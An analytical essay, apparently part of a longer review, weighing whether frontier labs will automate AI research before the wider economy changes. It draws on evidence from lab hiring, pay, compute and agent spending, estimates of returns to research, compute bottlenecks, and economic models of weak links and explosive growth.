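One argument against imminent automation is based on what labs spend rather than what they say about how much AI speeds up their research, because a lab loses money if it pays for the wrong things. Frontier labs know their own systems better than anyone, so if those systems could nearly replace researchers, the labs would stop competing to hire researchers. Instead, they keep hiring quickly and paying very well.

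### Replacing researchers or making them more valuable

AI that does only part of a researcher's job can raise researchers' pay, whereas the argument assumes that AI is a cheaper substitute for them. Suppose a project takes 30 hours of execution, such as coding and running experiments, and 10 hours of judgement about what to try and what the results mean. A researcher finishes one project a week, worth $50,000 to the lab. If AI takes over the execution for $5,000 a project, she can direct four projects a week, worth $200,000, for $20,000 in AI costs. Her weekly contribution rises from $50,000 to $180,000, which gives rival labs a reason to bid up her pay.

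If AI can later supply the judgement too, for another $5,000 a project, no lab would pay a person more than $20,000 a week to direct four projects. Pay could therefore rise while most of the work is being automated and collapse only when AI can do the last of it.

The rise depends on the lab having more good projects to run. If a shortage of compute keeps the lab to its old number of projects, it needs only a quarter of its researchers, and pay could fall even though AI still has no judgement. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues say that if AI lacks research taste and labs add AI much faster than people, each addition of AI is worth less than the last.

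High pay is therefore compatible with AI doing none of the research or most of it. It is good evidence only that labs still need people.

A lab that expects to replace its researchers with AI in two years still has good reason to hire them now. Their work may decide which lab automates research first, and a short lead becomes more valuable as automation gets closer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing for its initial public offering (IPO) as putting recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, at the core of its business plan.

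Anthropic's stock grants are also consistent with expecting AI research to be automated within a few years. In June 2026 the company had $23.7 billion of restricted-stock costs still to record over an average of about 2.1 years, or until about August 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has put the chance of an AI able to build its own successor at 60% by the end of 2028, a few months after that average period ends.

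### Who the labs are hiring

Cunningham and colleagues report Epoch AI's estimate that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025. Anthropic has kept up that pace. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* gives its headcount as roughly 940 at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, which is 2.7-fold growth a year.

Over the same period, Claude took over nearly all of Anthropic's coding. By September 2026 it wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's codebase, and the average volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Anthropic's earlier figure, an eightfold rise, was for the typical engineer in the second quarter, and a few very heavy users can raise an average far above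 that. Anthropic still wanted five times as many people, so writing code was probably not the main thing it needed them for.

But many of the new staff probably do no research. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 86-fold between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, and a company growing that fast needs people to sell its products and support its customers. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, counted the labs' advertised vacancies in early March 2026:

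| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | 12% | 7% |
| Sales and related work | 31% (17% a year earlier) | 28% (18% a year earlier) |
| Of which, technical help for customers adopting AI | 11% (5% a year earlier) | 17% (11% a year earlier) |

The 7% share for research is weak evidence that AI has begun to replace researchers, because it still represents about 50 openings at OpenAI. The company's 21 vacancies in chip development made up 3% of its list, which implies about 700 openings in all. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that one advertisement for a research engineer may lead to ten hires or none. The growth in sales is clearer, but it gives little information about research either way.

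Some of the vacancies were for people who would help automate other work. Anthropic was recruiting for teams that build realistic, long-running tasks for training agents, and OpenAI wanted researchers to develop training methods that use simulators and AI-generated feedback. Demand for such people should be highest before the automation is finished.

### Pay since 2025

Competition for researchers drew wide attention in June 2025, when Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A rival's account is poor evidence of what Meta paid, and a few extreme offers show little about ordinary researchers' pay.

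Anthropic's accounts are more useful, though they cover all staff. Personnel cost the company $1.711 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $489 million a year earlier (Hale, 2026, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*). That is about $322,000 per employee for the quarter, or nearly $1.3 million a year. Total personnel cost grew 3.5-fold over the year, so if headcount grew 2.7-fold, its average annual rate, the cost per employee rose by roughly 30%.

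Pay has not collapsed as AI has taken over more of the work. The increase in pay is weaker evidence that people have become more valuable, because nearly two-thirds of the cost is stock. When a company's share price rises, granting the same number of shares costs more on paper, even if the company values its staff no more than before.

Reports of enormous staff wealth are even less relevant to the question. Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, with an average exercise price of $2.91 a share, while the company was preparing to sell shares at $83. Those gains mostly reflect the rise in the company's value since it granted the options. The value of an employee's offer on the day they were hired would be a better indication of what the company expected them to contribute.

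### What the split of spending reveals

Pay is easier to interpret alongside a lab's other spending. Cunningham and colleagues use a standard economic result to infer what a lab believes from how it divides its budget. Suppose a lab spends $100 million on research, with $30 million going to salaries, $60 million to experimental compute and $10 million to inference compute for its agents. If the lab is minimising its costs, the last dollar it spends on each must add the same amount of research. Otherwise it could get more research by moving a dollar from one to another.

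Hiring 1% more researchers costs this lab $0.3 million. Buying 1% more experimental compute costs $0.6 million, so it must add twice as much research. A 1% increase in all three inputs costs $1 million and, on an index scaled so that doubling every input doubles research effort, adds 1%. The extra researchers must then account for 0.3 of that 1%. In general:

percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of an input = that input's share of spending

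Economists call the left-hand side the input's elasticity. The earlier worked example used an exponent of one third by the same reasoning, since pay made up about a third of the cost of training models.

Anthropic's filing allows a rough update. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $8.95 billion on compute, of which at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use, by the estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Personnel cost $3.152 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That leaves out restricted stock, whose cost the company would record only once it had gone public. An offering in June would have added $2.9 billion, though some of that belongs to earlier periods. Labour's share of research spending then depends on how many employees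 count as researchers:

| | Reported personnel costs | Adding all $2.9 billion of restricted stock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All personnel spending is for research | 35% | 51% |
| Half of it is for research | 21% | 34% |

An exponent of about one third fits these figures better than Greenblatt's 0.55, which is higher than the exponent in even the most generous case. The compute figure includes final training runs, which arguably should be excluded. Excluding them would change little if Anthropic resembles OpenAI, where they took about 10% of research and development compute in 2024.

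The method's weaknesses matter more than the exact share. It estimates what a lab believes an input adds, and the lab may be wrong. It also describes the effects of small changes, so a labour share of a third does not show what would happen if AI supplied a hundred times as much labour. Labs also can't adjust their compute quickly. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its spending in early 2026 partly reflects what it expected in 2024 and 2025, before agents did much of its work.

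Shortages cause a further problem, because if compute is worth more to a lab than its price, its share of spending understates what extra experiments would add. Anthropic says that customers want more compute than it has, so an hour of computing may be worth more to the company than it paid. In August 2026, new security rules cut the computing power OpenAI used for one kind of training on its most advanced models, the Astra class, by 59% in a week. Work on other models absorbed about 85% of the freed compute, which suggests that labs have plenty of other uses for it.

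Anthropic's commitments suggest that labour's share will fall. Its five largest compute deals would cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the capacity. If two-thirds of that went to research, Anthropic would have to spend about five times as much on personnel as it did in the third quarter to keep labour's share at 35%. But some of the deals are easy to cancel, and much of the capacity may go to customers. A falling labour share would not by itself show that AI was replacing researchers, because buying more chips for experiments would also lower it. To tell whether AI is replacing them, one needs to know how much the labs spend on running agents.

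### Spending on agents

In mid-August 2026 the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of AI agents' work a day, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI values this at API prices, which are what outside developers pay. No comparable pay figure is available for OpenAI's researchers, so the table uses Anthropic's average personnel cost of about $1.3 million a year:

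| | Median researcher | 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent use per day | $600 | $7,000 |
| Over 250 working days | $150,000 | $1.75 million |
| Compared with average personnel cost | 12% | 136% |

The median understates the organisation's total use. If a tenth of its members use at least $7,000 a day and another four-tenths use at least $600, the average is at least $940 a day, or $235,000 a year, which is close to a fifth of the personnel cost. For the heaviest users, agents cost more than employing the person who directs them.

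API prices may overstate what this use costs OpenAI. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue. At that ratio, agents would cost about $22,500 a year to run for the median researcher and about $260,000 for one at the 90th percentile. But if OpenAI could have sold the same capacity to customers, the full API price is the better measure, because OpenAI gives up that revenue by using the chips internally.

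The annual totals are also not forecasts. Tomasz Tunguz, an investor, notes that the median was $14 a day in late March, so it had risen more than fortyfold in under five months. He gets $2.5 million a year for the 90th percentile by counting every day, including weekends.

Fortune (2026) notes that the 90th percentile is more than ten times the median, and suggests that a few people are comfortable directing many agents while most use them more sparingly. If so, agents still depend on the skill of the person directing them, and people with that skill should earn more. But OpenAI counts managers and infrastructure staff as researchers, so different jobs may explain part of the gap. Researchers may also use agents freely because they don't pay for them, in which case the spending would be weaker evidence of how much OpenAI thinks agents are worth.

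At Anthropic, the value of Claude's internal use at list prices passed monthly personnel costs, excluding stock, in April 2026. Rai reports that this value rose more than 250-fold between January and September, doubling every month on average. Stock makes up most of what Anthropic pays its staff, so the value of usage would have needed to roughly triple to pass the full cost of personnel. At the average growth rate, that would have taken less than two months. The company kept hiring throughout, and its engineers spent more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work. So far, AI seems to be changing what these employees do more than replacing them.

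In July 2026 OpenAI also said that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started below 1%, but the benefit of giving agents more compute depends heavily on where it ended. Suppose compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending. If the agents' share of compute rose from 0.01% to 1%, then by the cost-share rule, doubling the agents' compute would add only about 0.5% to research effort. If it rose from 0.3% to 30%, the same doubling would add about 15%.

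Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what labs spend on inference for research, and assume that it is still a small part of the total. When spending is changing this fast, the rule may also underestimate how much the agents contribute, because a lab that multiplies an input's share of its budget by 100 in six months was probably spending too little on it for at least part of that time.

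## Whether faster AI research would sustain itself

When a lab uses AI to find better algorithms, it gets more capable AI, which can find even better algorithms. Computers also helped engineers design better computers without causing runaway growth, so the outcome depends on how strong the loop is. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in the number of human researchers or in training compute. Without such an acceleration, automation could still speed up AI research a great deal, but the extra speed would wear off.

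### Returns to research effort

Better AI adds to the effort a lab can put into research, but each further improvement is usually harder to find than the last. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research effort, written r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If doubling research effort doubles efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2.

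Suppose AI has taken over all AI research, and that doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. In a simple version of the standard model, each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, which gives these times:

| r | First doubling | Second | Fifth | Tenth |
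| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 4.5 months | 5.9 months | 13.6 months | 55 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 3.4 months | 1.5 months | 11 days |

The last row is close to a case that Chan and colleagues work through, in which AI progress becomes ten times as fast within about 18 months. The formula cannot hold for long after that, because it implies infinitely many doublings in less than 19 months.

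Even with an r below 1, progress could speed up dramatically for a while. If full automation immediately made research ten times as fast, then with an r of 0.6 efficiency would double ten times, a thousandfold gain, in about 21 months, compared with 45 months at today's pace. By then, doublings would take longer than they do now, but the lab might already have built transformative AI.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It compared how fast software improved in each field with how fast the number of published papers grew. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The uncertainty is large, as Chan and colleagues give 90% intervals of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and of 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38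 to 2.71 for the other two fields.

Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. Language models, for example, use residual connections, which owe much to computer vision research that a count of language papers leaves out. Labs also used far more compute during the period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger experiments.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, based on OpenAI's own inputs since late 2022. Algorithmic efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year on a logarithmic scale, which means it tripled. Compute grew by 1.3 and staff by 0.85. They guess that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, which gives:

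r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Both methods use data from years when compute was growing. If the stock of chips were fixed, only AI labour would grow, so Ho and Whitfill multiply r by labour's share of about one third. The estimates from paper counts then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the estimate from OpenAI's inputs to 0.3. With Greenblatt's higher exponent of 0.55 for labour, the language-model estimate would be 1.05, just above the threshold. The headline range of 1.2 to 1.9 therefore supports a self-sustaining acceleration only if extra labour can largely make up for a shortage of experiments.

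### How strong the loop is now

These estimates of r apply once AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, better technology helps in two ways, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats separately. It lets the same compute do more of the work that AI can already do, and it lets AI take over tasks that only people could do before. Because the tasks depend on one another, making AI more efficient helps less and less unless AI also takes over more tasks.

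Cunningham and colleagues combine both effects in a single number, the gain in research effort from more capable AI. In their main calculation, acceleration sustains itself if:

return to research × gain in research effort from capability × gain in capability from algorithms > 1

The first term is r, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. For the third they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Multiplying training compute by about 2.7, one unit on a natural logarithmic scale, has gone with a rise of about 6.5 ECI points, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency is worth just as much. One ECI point must then add at least this much to research effort:

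1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15, or about 15%

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for faster AI research to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The available evidence suggests a smaller gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If AI has since made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point added:

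ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9%

Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have taken a gain of nearly twelvefold.

Even 9% is probably too high. The staff poll probably overstates the gain, and it was about a different model, Mythos Preview. It also measured only researchers' output rather than total research effort. If labour has an exponent of one third, a fourfold gain in output raises research effort by only about 3% per ECI point.

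But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise in the gain per point. Suppose AI made researchers 1.5 times as productive over the first 12 points, then raised that to 4 times over the last four. Each of the last four points would have increased researchers' output by about 25%, and research effort by 8% with an exponent of one third. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and Chan and colleagues judge that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

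Older estimates imply that one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more AI agents. As a rough check, the cost-share rule then implies that a point would add 15% to research effort only if agents accounted for at least half of a lab's research spending. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the actual share is still small.

They say they have almost no direct evidence for the middle term. The first term is also uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary so much. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put it at about 2.1-fold a year through 2023, while one later estimate, for the whole of model development, is tenfold. With research effort still tripling each year, the threshold changes as follows:

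| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1-fold | 0.68 | 23% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold figure were right, a 9% gain per point would already be enough, but a 3% gain would not. The calculation gives some reason to think the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but it could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. It is therefore useful mainly for showing which numbers labs would need to publish.

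### Whether experiments would run short

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the most direct attempt to measure whether labour can replace experimental compute. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek, from 2014 to 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the labs bought much more of it per employee, which suggests that compute and labour are good substitutes, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58. If the elasticity is above 1, a growing supply of AI researchers could keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips, provided ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, the shortage of compute eventually stops the acceleration, unless improvements become easier to find as AI advances.

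But larger models may require larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models, instead of raw compute, the elasticity fell to about zero. Extra researchers would then be useless without extra experiments.

Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Their first estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when they changed how they calculated compute prices.

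Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. A lab whose algorithms become ten times as efficient can repeat last year's experiments with a tenth of the compute. But the lab will also use that gain to train a better model, and if experiments have to grow with the models, testing ideas for the new one may take as much compute as before. The argument is strongest where small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models. Researchers can already make some of these predictions, and AI would ease the compute shortage further if it kept getting better at making them.

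A shortage of compute could also start to limit progress only after a very large speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought describes a case in which compute and labour are mild complements, with an elasticity of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast. That ceiling assumes that labour and compute start with equal weight. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, the ceiling falls to about 8 times, compared with the 1.5 times calculated earlier for an elasticity of 0.5. Small differences in how well labour replaces experiments therefore determine whether a lab gains decades of progress or a few months.

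In the comments, Davidson agrees that a good argument against strong complementarity between labour and compute is that their ratio has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. He finds this less convincing if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models.

### Improvements that depend on scale

Some algorithms help only when a lab has enough compute to exploit them. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing or replacing parts of small language models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed to perform as well. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Together, the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested reduced the compute small models needed by a factor of only 7.9. With published estimates for changes they did not test, the total reduction was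 still less than a factor of 100.

Scale explains much of the gap. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the performance target became more demanding. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets, the total gain rose to 3,360-fold. The move to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training data together accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

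This could weaken the loop. A lab with no new chips would get less from each discovery, and it might overlook the best ones because their advantages barely show in small tests. This would also undermine the figure of 6.5 ECI points, which is based on the assumption that a gain in algorithmic efficiency is worth as much as an equal gain in compute.

The study extrapolates very far from its experiments, in which the largest model had about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It also stops in 2023 and does not test better training data or recent advances in reinforcement learning.

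Another possible explanation for the pattern, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that labs found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. Labs might look for different algorithms if their compute stopped growing. Some progress has clearly occurred at a fixed level of performance. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model whose performance is now very modest, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

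### Millions of researchers at once

Full automation would increase the number of researchers far beyond anything in the historical data. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that might take a person a day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

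Large numbers of researchers could get in each other's way. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that standard models wrongly allow unlimited effort to produce unlimited progress at once. He imagines a robot factory trying to double its productivity in ten minutes. No matter how many of today's engineers it hires, they must find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next. AI researchers face the same problem because each step of training depends on earlier ones, and a million agents are useful only if they pursue different ideas and learn from one another's results.

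Better tools can raise this limit, for example by helping teams of agents divide up a project. In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast such tools improve. If they improve as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual condition for an explosion still applies. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, the explosion comes later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary growth, automation speeds up progress but does not keep accelerating it.

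He thinks automation would probably still cause a technological explosion, partly because copies of an AI can share code and results without years of training. But an r above 1 would not be enough to predict such an explosion.

Experiments with today's agents show strong diminishing returns. METR paid for agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

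The NanoGPT result comes from one test on one narrow problem. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such tests may reveal little about full automation. Today's agents can run out of ideas because they cannot do the whole job, and an AI that could do the whole job might not run out. This is a fair reason not to treat the result as a permanent limit, but it also means that evidence from current agents cannot show that the loop will sustain itself later.

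### Paying for more compute

If better AI brings in more money, labs can buy more compute, which helps them improve AI further. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with a technological one, in which advances in one field, such as chip design, help research in others. In the paper's model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

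They also run a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. If AI has fully automated software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, simulated growth becomes infinite within six years. That is impossible in a real economy, so the result is best read as a sign of very rapid acceleration. Tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent this acceleration if automation advances fast enough. The simulation supports the idea that labs could change before the wider economy, because it assumes very little automation elsewhere. But it also assumes that software research is already fully automated, which is a large part of what forecasters disagree about.

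For a single lab, the economic loop can run on revenue instead of GDP. A rough calculation with Cunningham and colleagues' formula shows how much this could matter. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, while training compute has grown four- to fivefold and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Suppose that better models caused all the growth in revenue, that labs' purchases of compute rise in line with revenue, and that compute makes up two-thirds of research spending. Leaving out data, and using the generous 9% figure for research effort, the three loops add up to:

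0.56 (better algorithms) + 0.42 (more training compute) + 0.28 (more compute for research) ≈ 1.26

The total is above 1, but better algorithms alone contribute well under 1. If only half of the revenue growth came from better models and the rest came from existing models reaching more customers, the total would be about 0.9. Whether progress keeps accelerating could therefore depend on access to money, even while AI companies remain a small part of the economy.

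Labs can also spend more than they earn, because outside investors pay for much of their spending. These investors only need to expect large profits later, so compute can grow rapidly without current productivity gains. That growth can stop suddenly if investors no longer expect those profits. Local opposition is another obstacle, and contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

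Eventually the amounts become too large for this to continue without broad growth. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that labs will "run out of GDP", meaning that productivity may grow too slowly to support ever larger investment in AI research. They cite a forthcoming paper by Halperin for the argument. Korinek and McKelvey's estimates give a sense of when this might happen. Suppose that American spending on compute for AI research and training grows from its 2025 level of 0.37% of GDP by 142% a year, the rate for all AI computing in 2025. If GDP grows by 5% a year before inflation, the share will be:

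| Year | Share of American GDP |
| --- | --- |
| 2026 | 0.85% |
| 2027 | 2% |
| 2028 | 4.5% |
| 2029 | 10% |
| 2030 | 24% |

The figure for 2030 exceeds total current US capital investment, so growth in spending would have to slow before then. Even the increase in 2028 would show clearly in the national accounts, even if AI had not made anyone outside the labs more productive. On these figures, labs could sustain the current growth in spending for perhaps two or three more years without broad economic gains. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 falls within that period. If full automation took until the mid-2030s, labs would probably need AI to raise output across the economy first, or would have to manage with much slower growth in compute.

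## From faster AI research to effects outside the labs

If automated research speeds up, labs will soon have much better algorithms. For the labs-first view to be right, those algorithms must also produce systems that can transform the world. An AI that is very good at making its successor cheaper to train may be no use on a hospital ward or a building site.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues model this by dividing AI's capabilities into narrow ones, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which raise economic output. Better algorithms improve both, but only narrow capabilities feed back into research. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while the economy grew at its usual pace.

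For broad capabilities to accelerate too, research must speed up enough to more than offset any decline in how much each gain in algorithmic efficiency improves them. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows 15% faster after each doubling. If each doubling also makes further efficiency gains 10% less useful for broad capabilities, progress in those capabilities still speeds up, by about 3.5% per doubling. If each doubling makes further gains 20% less useful, progress slows by 8% per doubling. After ten doublings in the second case, algorithms would be improving about four times as fast as at the start, but broad capabilities would be improving less than half as fast.

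A shortage of data could weaken the link between faster AI research and effects outside the labs. AI research offers fast, checkable feedback, but Chan and colleagues note that feedback may be slower, noisier or more expensive in fields such as biology. They also expect internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress, and think people may struggle to produce useful examples for systems that surpass them.

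Cunningham and colleagues found no direct estimates of whether the link is weakening. Their best guess is that it is holding steady, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have risen by nearly the same amount each time training compute has grown by a given factor. But Epoch AI builds the index from benchmarks, which favour tasks with checkable answers, so the index is better evidence of narrow capabilities than of broad ones. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. That could reflect slow adoption as much as limits in what AI can do.

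The labs-first view can hold even if broad capabilities improve at a steady or falling rate, as long as they become good enough to transform the world before today's systems have raised output broadly. If the link between faster research and broad capabilities weakens, this would take longer, giving the wider economy more time to change first.

Cunningham and colleagues expect narrow gains to appear first in software, games and mathematics, where AI can check its own work. AI might solve old problems in mathematics and make breakthroughs in computational chemistry that lead to new materials, while progress in messier fields stays slow. These narrow gains can't be fully separated from gains in the wider economy, since software and new materials are valuable in themselves.

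Narrow progress could also turn into broad progress suddenly. A system working to raise its benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far less data and keep learning while in use, roughly the ability Patel finds missing from today's models. But Cunningham and colleagues also think that agents good at measurable improvements may be poor at making major breakthroughs like this one, on which the spillover would depend.

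### Why output might rise slowly anyway

Even an AI with broad abilities might not raise output much at first. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat production as a set of tasks that depend on one another, so the tasks that improve slowly, which they call "weak links", hold back total output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives computers as an example. People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to compute.

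Suppose AI could do some tasks in unlimited amounts, and the output of all other tasks stayed the same. Total output would become this multiple of its old level:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that goes to the tasks AI takes over, and σ measures how easily one task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. The formula gives these increases in output:

| What AI supplies without limit | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
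| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software, at 2% of GDP | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive labour, at a third of GDP | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| All cognitive labour, at half of GDP | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports that, in the published version of his essay, Jones assumes cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs and puts the gain at 19%. That figure matches the table if σ is 0.2.

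These estimates are probably too low, because they are calculated as if the replaced workers stayed idle. With cognitive labour at a third of GDP and σ at 0.3, the estimated gain is 19%. If the replaced workers moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, labour in those tasks would double and the total gain would rise to nearly 50%, even with no new equipment.

A one-time gain of 50% would be extraordinary, but it could keep the economy growing at 30% a year for only about eighteen months. Weak links are therefore a more serious problem for the labs-first view than slow adoption. Cotra's conditional definition of transformative AI sets aside slow adoption, but not the need for nurses, electricians and factories. An AI that did all the world's desk work might still not meet that definition unless it also led to robots or other inventions that sped up physical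 work.

### Jones and Tonetti's projections

In Jones and Tonetti's full model, automation helps people find new ideas, which lead to better machines and more automation. They simulate the model with machines improving at two different speeds.

In the slower case, machines outpace workers by 3.6% a year, as Jones and Tonetti estimate they have in American business since 1950. Economic growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the faster case, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, outpacing workers by 9.5% a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless there are essential tasks that only people can ever do.

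These figures come from a March 2026 draft and have since changed. In January, Jones and Tonetti had estimated that incomes in 2060 would be 19% higher, compared with 13% in the March draft. In a May talk, Jones showed faster growth in both cases. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after another of Jones's talks, growth in the faster case now reaches 13% by 2040.

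The historical estimates are also fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT what share of tasks machines had taken over, and arrived at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half as fast, their minimum estimate of how far machines have outpaced workers falls from 3.6% a year to 0.1%. A different problem with the faster case is that it starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about double the normal American rate.

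The projections assume that research uses the same mix of goods and services as the rest of the economy, and this is the assumption that matters most for the dispute about order. Under it, AI automates research and ordinary production together, so labs cannot get ahead. The projections therefore show what might follow if the common-limits view is right about automation, but they are not evidence for that view. The simpler calculation in the table does not depend on this assumption, so it still applies if labs automate their research first.

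Bayesian Investor accepts that weak links matter but expects robots to be able to do general physical work by around 2030, after which people would no longer be the weak links. Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, with energy among the constraints, and adds that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. The objection is right that automating the remaining tasks matters most, since Jones and Tonetti also get explosive growth once machines can do every task. The 2030 date for robots is much less certain, since it rests partly on the assumption that AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones.

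### From partial to full automation

Tom Davidson forecast a much faster transition in a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that the necessary changes would be profitable and that organisations could make them within a year if they prioritised them.

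Davidson first estimated how much harder the second kind of AI would be to train. His best guess was that it would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, but he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. He then simulated how fast it would grow. With his best-guess inputs, the transition takes about 12 years without AI automation and 5 years if AI helps automate research and the wider economy. When he varied the inputs to reflect his uncertainty, the median was about 3 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. His own forecast had the same median but a wider range, from about four months to 20 years.

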